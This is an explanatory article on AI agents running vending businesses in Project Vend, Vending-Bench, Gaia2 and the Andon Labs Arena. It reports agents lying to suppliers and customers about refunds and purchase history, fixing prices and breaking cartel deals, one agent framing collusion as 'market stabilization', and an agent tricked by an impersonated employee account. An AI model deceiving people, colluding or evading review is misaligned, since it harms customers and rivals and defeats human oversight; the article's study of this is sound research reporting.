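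On paper, the happy hour cost the agent about $493,000 and brought in $40. When somebody then asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling orders. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal helps to counter a stream of exploitative requests. This suggests that the agents could often work out which action was best for their balance, but stopped basing their decisions on the balance during a long conversation.

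Another missing fact almost led an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agents could see only the names of Slack users, so people created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to agree to the sale. Better business sense would not have helped the agent tell the two accounts apart. The sale failed only because a person had to approve every purchase.

### Checklists and a chief executive

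For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the agent's instructions, and added a database of customers and orders. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, collect payment before ordering, and set itself reminders. The shop grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

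Requiring the agent to follow a procedure was among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. A second agent that only designed and ordered merchandise also did well, and even made a profit on some tungsten cubes.

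Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This made the manager a weak check on the shopkeeper.

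Both agents were ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan at once. The right action was unclear because the agents lacked a fact, and telling them was enough. But nobody equipping a shopkeeper with tools would think to include a warning about onions, so this is also an example of McCarthy's problem of the list that nobody can complete.

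It is hard to say which change improved the shop's results, because the model, tools and instructions changed together, and Anthropic admits that its staff had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. The agent came under pressure again when reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

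### A simulated vending machine

A simulation lets researchers repeat the same month with different models. Backlund and Petersson (2025) had already built one, *Vending-Bench*, at Andon Labs before the office shop opened. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, and has a helper program fill the machine and collect the cash. Simulated demand depends on price, variety, the weather, and the day and month. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the value of its cash and unsold stock.

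| Who ran the machine | Average final value | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one run of five hours | $844 | $844 | 67, the end of the run |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Each model had five runs. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked sales of every product and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human player missed. It sold nothing in its worst run.

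Most collapses began when the agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. They sometimes came later in the day, so the attempt to stock the machine failed. Waiting a few hours or checking the inventory again would have solved the problem. Instead, o3-mini looked for somebody to complain to and later spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action without calling the tool to perform it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

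The agent had lost $24 by then and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days, so waiting was far cheaper than giving up. It had also misread the rules as ending the business after ten days without a sale.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether long inputs caused the failures. The agents could process only the latest 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of their history, plus whatever they looked up in their notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its history reached that limit, and across the models, the date an agent reached the limit correlated little with the date its sales stopped. This is good evidence that growing input wasn't the sole cause. It doesn't rule out forgetting, because an agent starts to lose its oldest information only once it reaches the limit, and the loss may take weeks to matter.

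### How much stronger models have fixed

*Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro reached $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 then raised the record to $8,018, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports. Claude Opus 5 has since set a new record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

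The best models can now run the simulated shop profitably for a year, while the best model of early 2025 stopped selling after about 100 days on average. A late delivery no longer routinely ruins their business. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, so Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of what seems possible. The models still fall short mostly in commercial judgement, such as finding cheap suppliers and setting prices well.

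Progress has also been uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless upgrade to a "membership". It also often left its vending machine mostly empty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares these failures to those of much weaker models.

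The same model did better when Andon Labs turned its reasoning effort down from "Max" to "High". At "Max" it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost useful information each time. If so, reasoning more about each decision made the agent worse at running the business because it remembered less about earlier ones.

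A single balance doesn't show which of these causes was responsible. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why an agent succeeded or failed, so it also measures what happens at each site and how performance changes over time.

### When the world doesn't wait

In the original *Vending-Bench*, each action moves the simulated clock forward by a fixed amount, from five minutes to five hours, no matter how long the agent thinks first. A real shopkeeper, however, may lose a customer by spending an hour on a reply.

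Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta researchers released in 2025, removes this advantage. The agent runs errands on a simulated phone with apps such as email, messaging and a calendar, and events happen whether or not it has finished. A friend may reply that the proposed time no longer works, or an order may have to go out within minutes of a message. The user's request stays the same, but a plan that was right at the start can be wrong by the time the agent carries it out.

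In the results published with the benchmark, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting did best, completing 42% of tasks at the first attempt. It did poorly on tasks with tight timing, where long reasoning uses up the time available. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The conflict between deciding well and deciding in time is harder to remove, because the best amount of thinking depends on the situation, as with the wait for remote assistance in the San Francisco blackout.

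### Lying to suppliers and fixing prices

An agent that can stay on task for a year can also carry out plans that the 2025 models could not have kept up. Claude Opus 4.6 set its record partly by lying. It told a customer that it had paid a refund when it hadn't, and it deceived suppliers about its purchase history. Claude World, a fan site that summarises Andon Labs' findings, reports that the agent won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought 500 units a month from them alone, when it had been ordering from others.

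Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, in which several agents each operate a machine at the same location and can email each other. In July 2026 it pitted Opus 5 against Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

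Suppose 90 customers a day always choose the cheapest bottle and divide evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three sellers makes a daily profit of 30 × $0.65, or $19.50. If one seller drops its price to $2.14, it gets all 90 customers and makes $57.60 a day until the others respond. An agent that maximises its balance has all the facts it needs to see that cutting its price raises that balance, but doing so means breaking a promise on top of making an illegal agreement.

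Opus 5 came second. It broke agreements eleven times, compared with twice for Sol and once for Kimi K3, the Japanese news site TechFeed reports. It abandoned a deal with Kimi K3, which did not find out for a week. It also set itself up as a wholesaler without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they accepted its retail prices. It falsely claimed to have better offers from other suppliers, as TechRepublic also reports.

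The agents often recognised what they were doing. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With only 12 runs each, two models equally prone to collusion would differ by that much about one time in ten. But Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in five runs of the Arena.

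The missing-fact test clearly places the problem in the objective here. Telling Fable 5 that price-fixing is illegal would add nothing, because it had already written that down. The objective gave the agents no reason to let the law or honesty override the bank balance. The instructions for *Vending-Bench 2* tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. Agents in the Arena are also threatened with shutdown if they earn too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports. This goal is incomplete in the same sense as a reward that leaves out lava, except that these agents could tell what was missing.

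### Does profit require cheating?

These results don't show that an agent has to deceive to earn a high score. Andon Labs found price-fixing but no deception in Opus 4.8's runs, and the model earned less than its predecessor, but its losses to fraudulent suppliers and its empty machine had little to do with honesty. Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers and still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. In the Arena, Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude, so an agent can evidently do well without a cartel, at least against these opponents.

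When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, its reasoning usually mentioned possible punishment, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more often cited ethics. An agent that avoids price-fixing because somebody might report it would have less reason to hold back when nobody is watching.

The agents also frequently recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers weren't real, so its conduct may be a poor guide to how it would treat real ones. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models reliably distinguish a benchmark from real business, as people distinguish a video game from real life. The 2025 office machines give some evidence from real deployments, but they ran weaker models with a different fault. Nearly all the deception Andon Labs found there was an attempt to please a customer, such as inventing a four-person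 pricing team when somebody asked who set the prices.

Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published days before the Arena results, that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". According to TechFeed, Anthropic had also measured a lower rate of deception than in its other recent models. Anthropic's findings and the Arena results can both be correct, because Anthropic averaged over many kinds of situation, while Andon Labs tested one in which deceiving others is profitable.

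The evidence suggests that failures caused by a missing fact are disappearing as models get stronger. Stronger models wait for the delivery, check the cost before quoting a price, and cancel an illegal contract when they learn of the law. But when the instructions reward only profit, the same competence can lead to unwanted actions, because an agent has to keep track of promises, rivals and prices for weeks before it can profit from breaking an agreement. GPT-5.5's refusals suggest that this outcome is not inevitable.

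A designer could add the missing requirements and rank them above profit, as a rulebook does for a car. Andon Labs could test how much of the misconduct comes from the instructions by running the same models with an order to earn what they can within the law, instead of an order to do whatever it takes. If the models still formed cartels, the original wording could not be the only cause.

Human approval of purchases stopped the $5 MacBooks, but it would not be enough. A reviewer checking an order for 500 drinks at 40% off would see a good price, and would have to read the emails to learn that the agent lied to get it.
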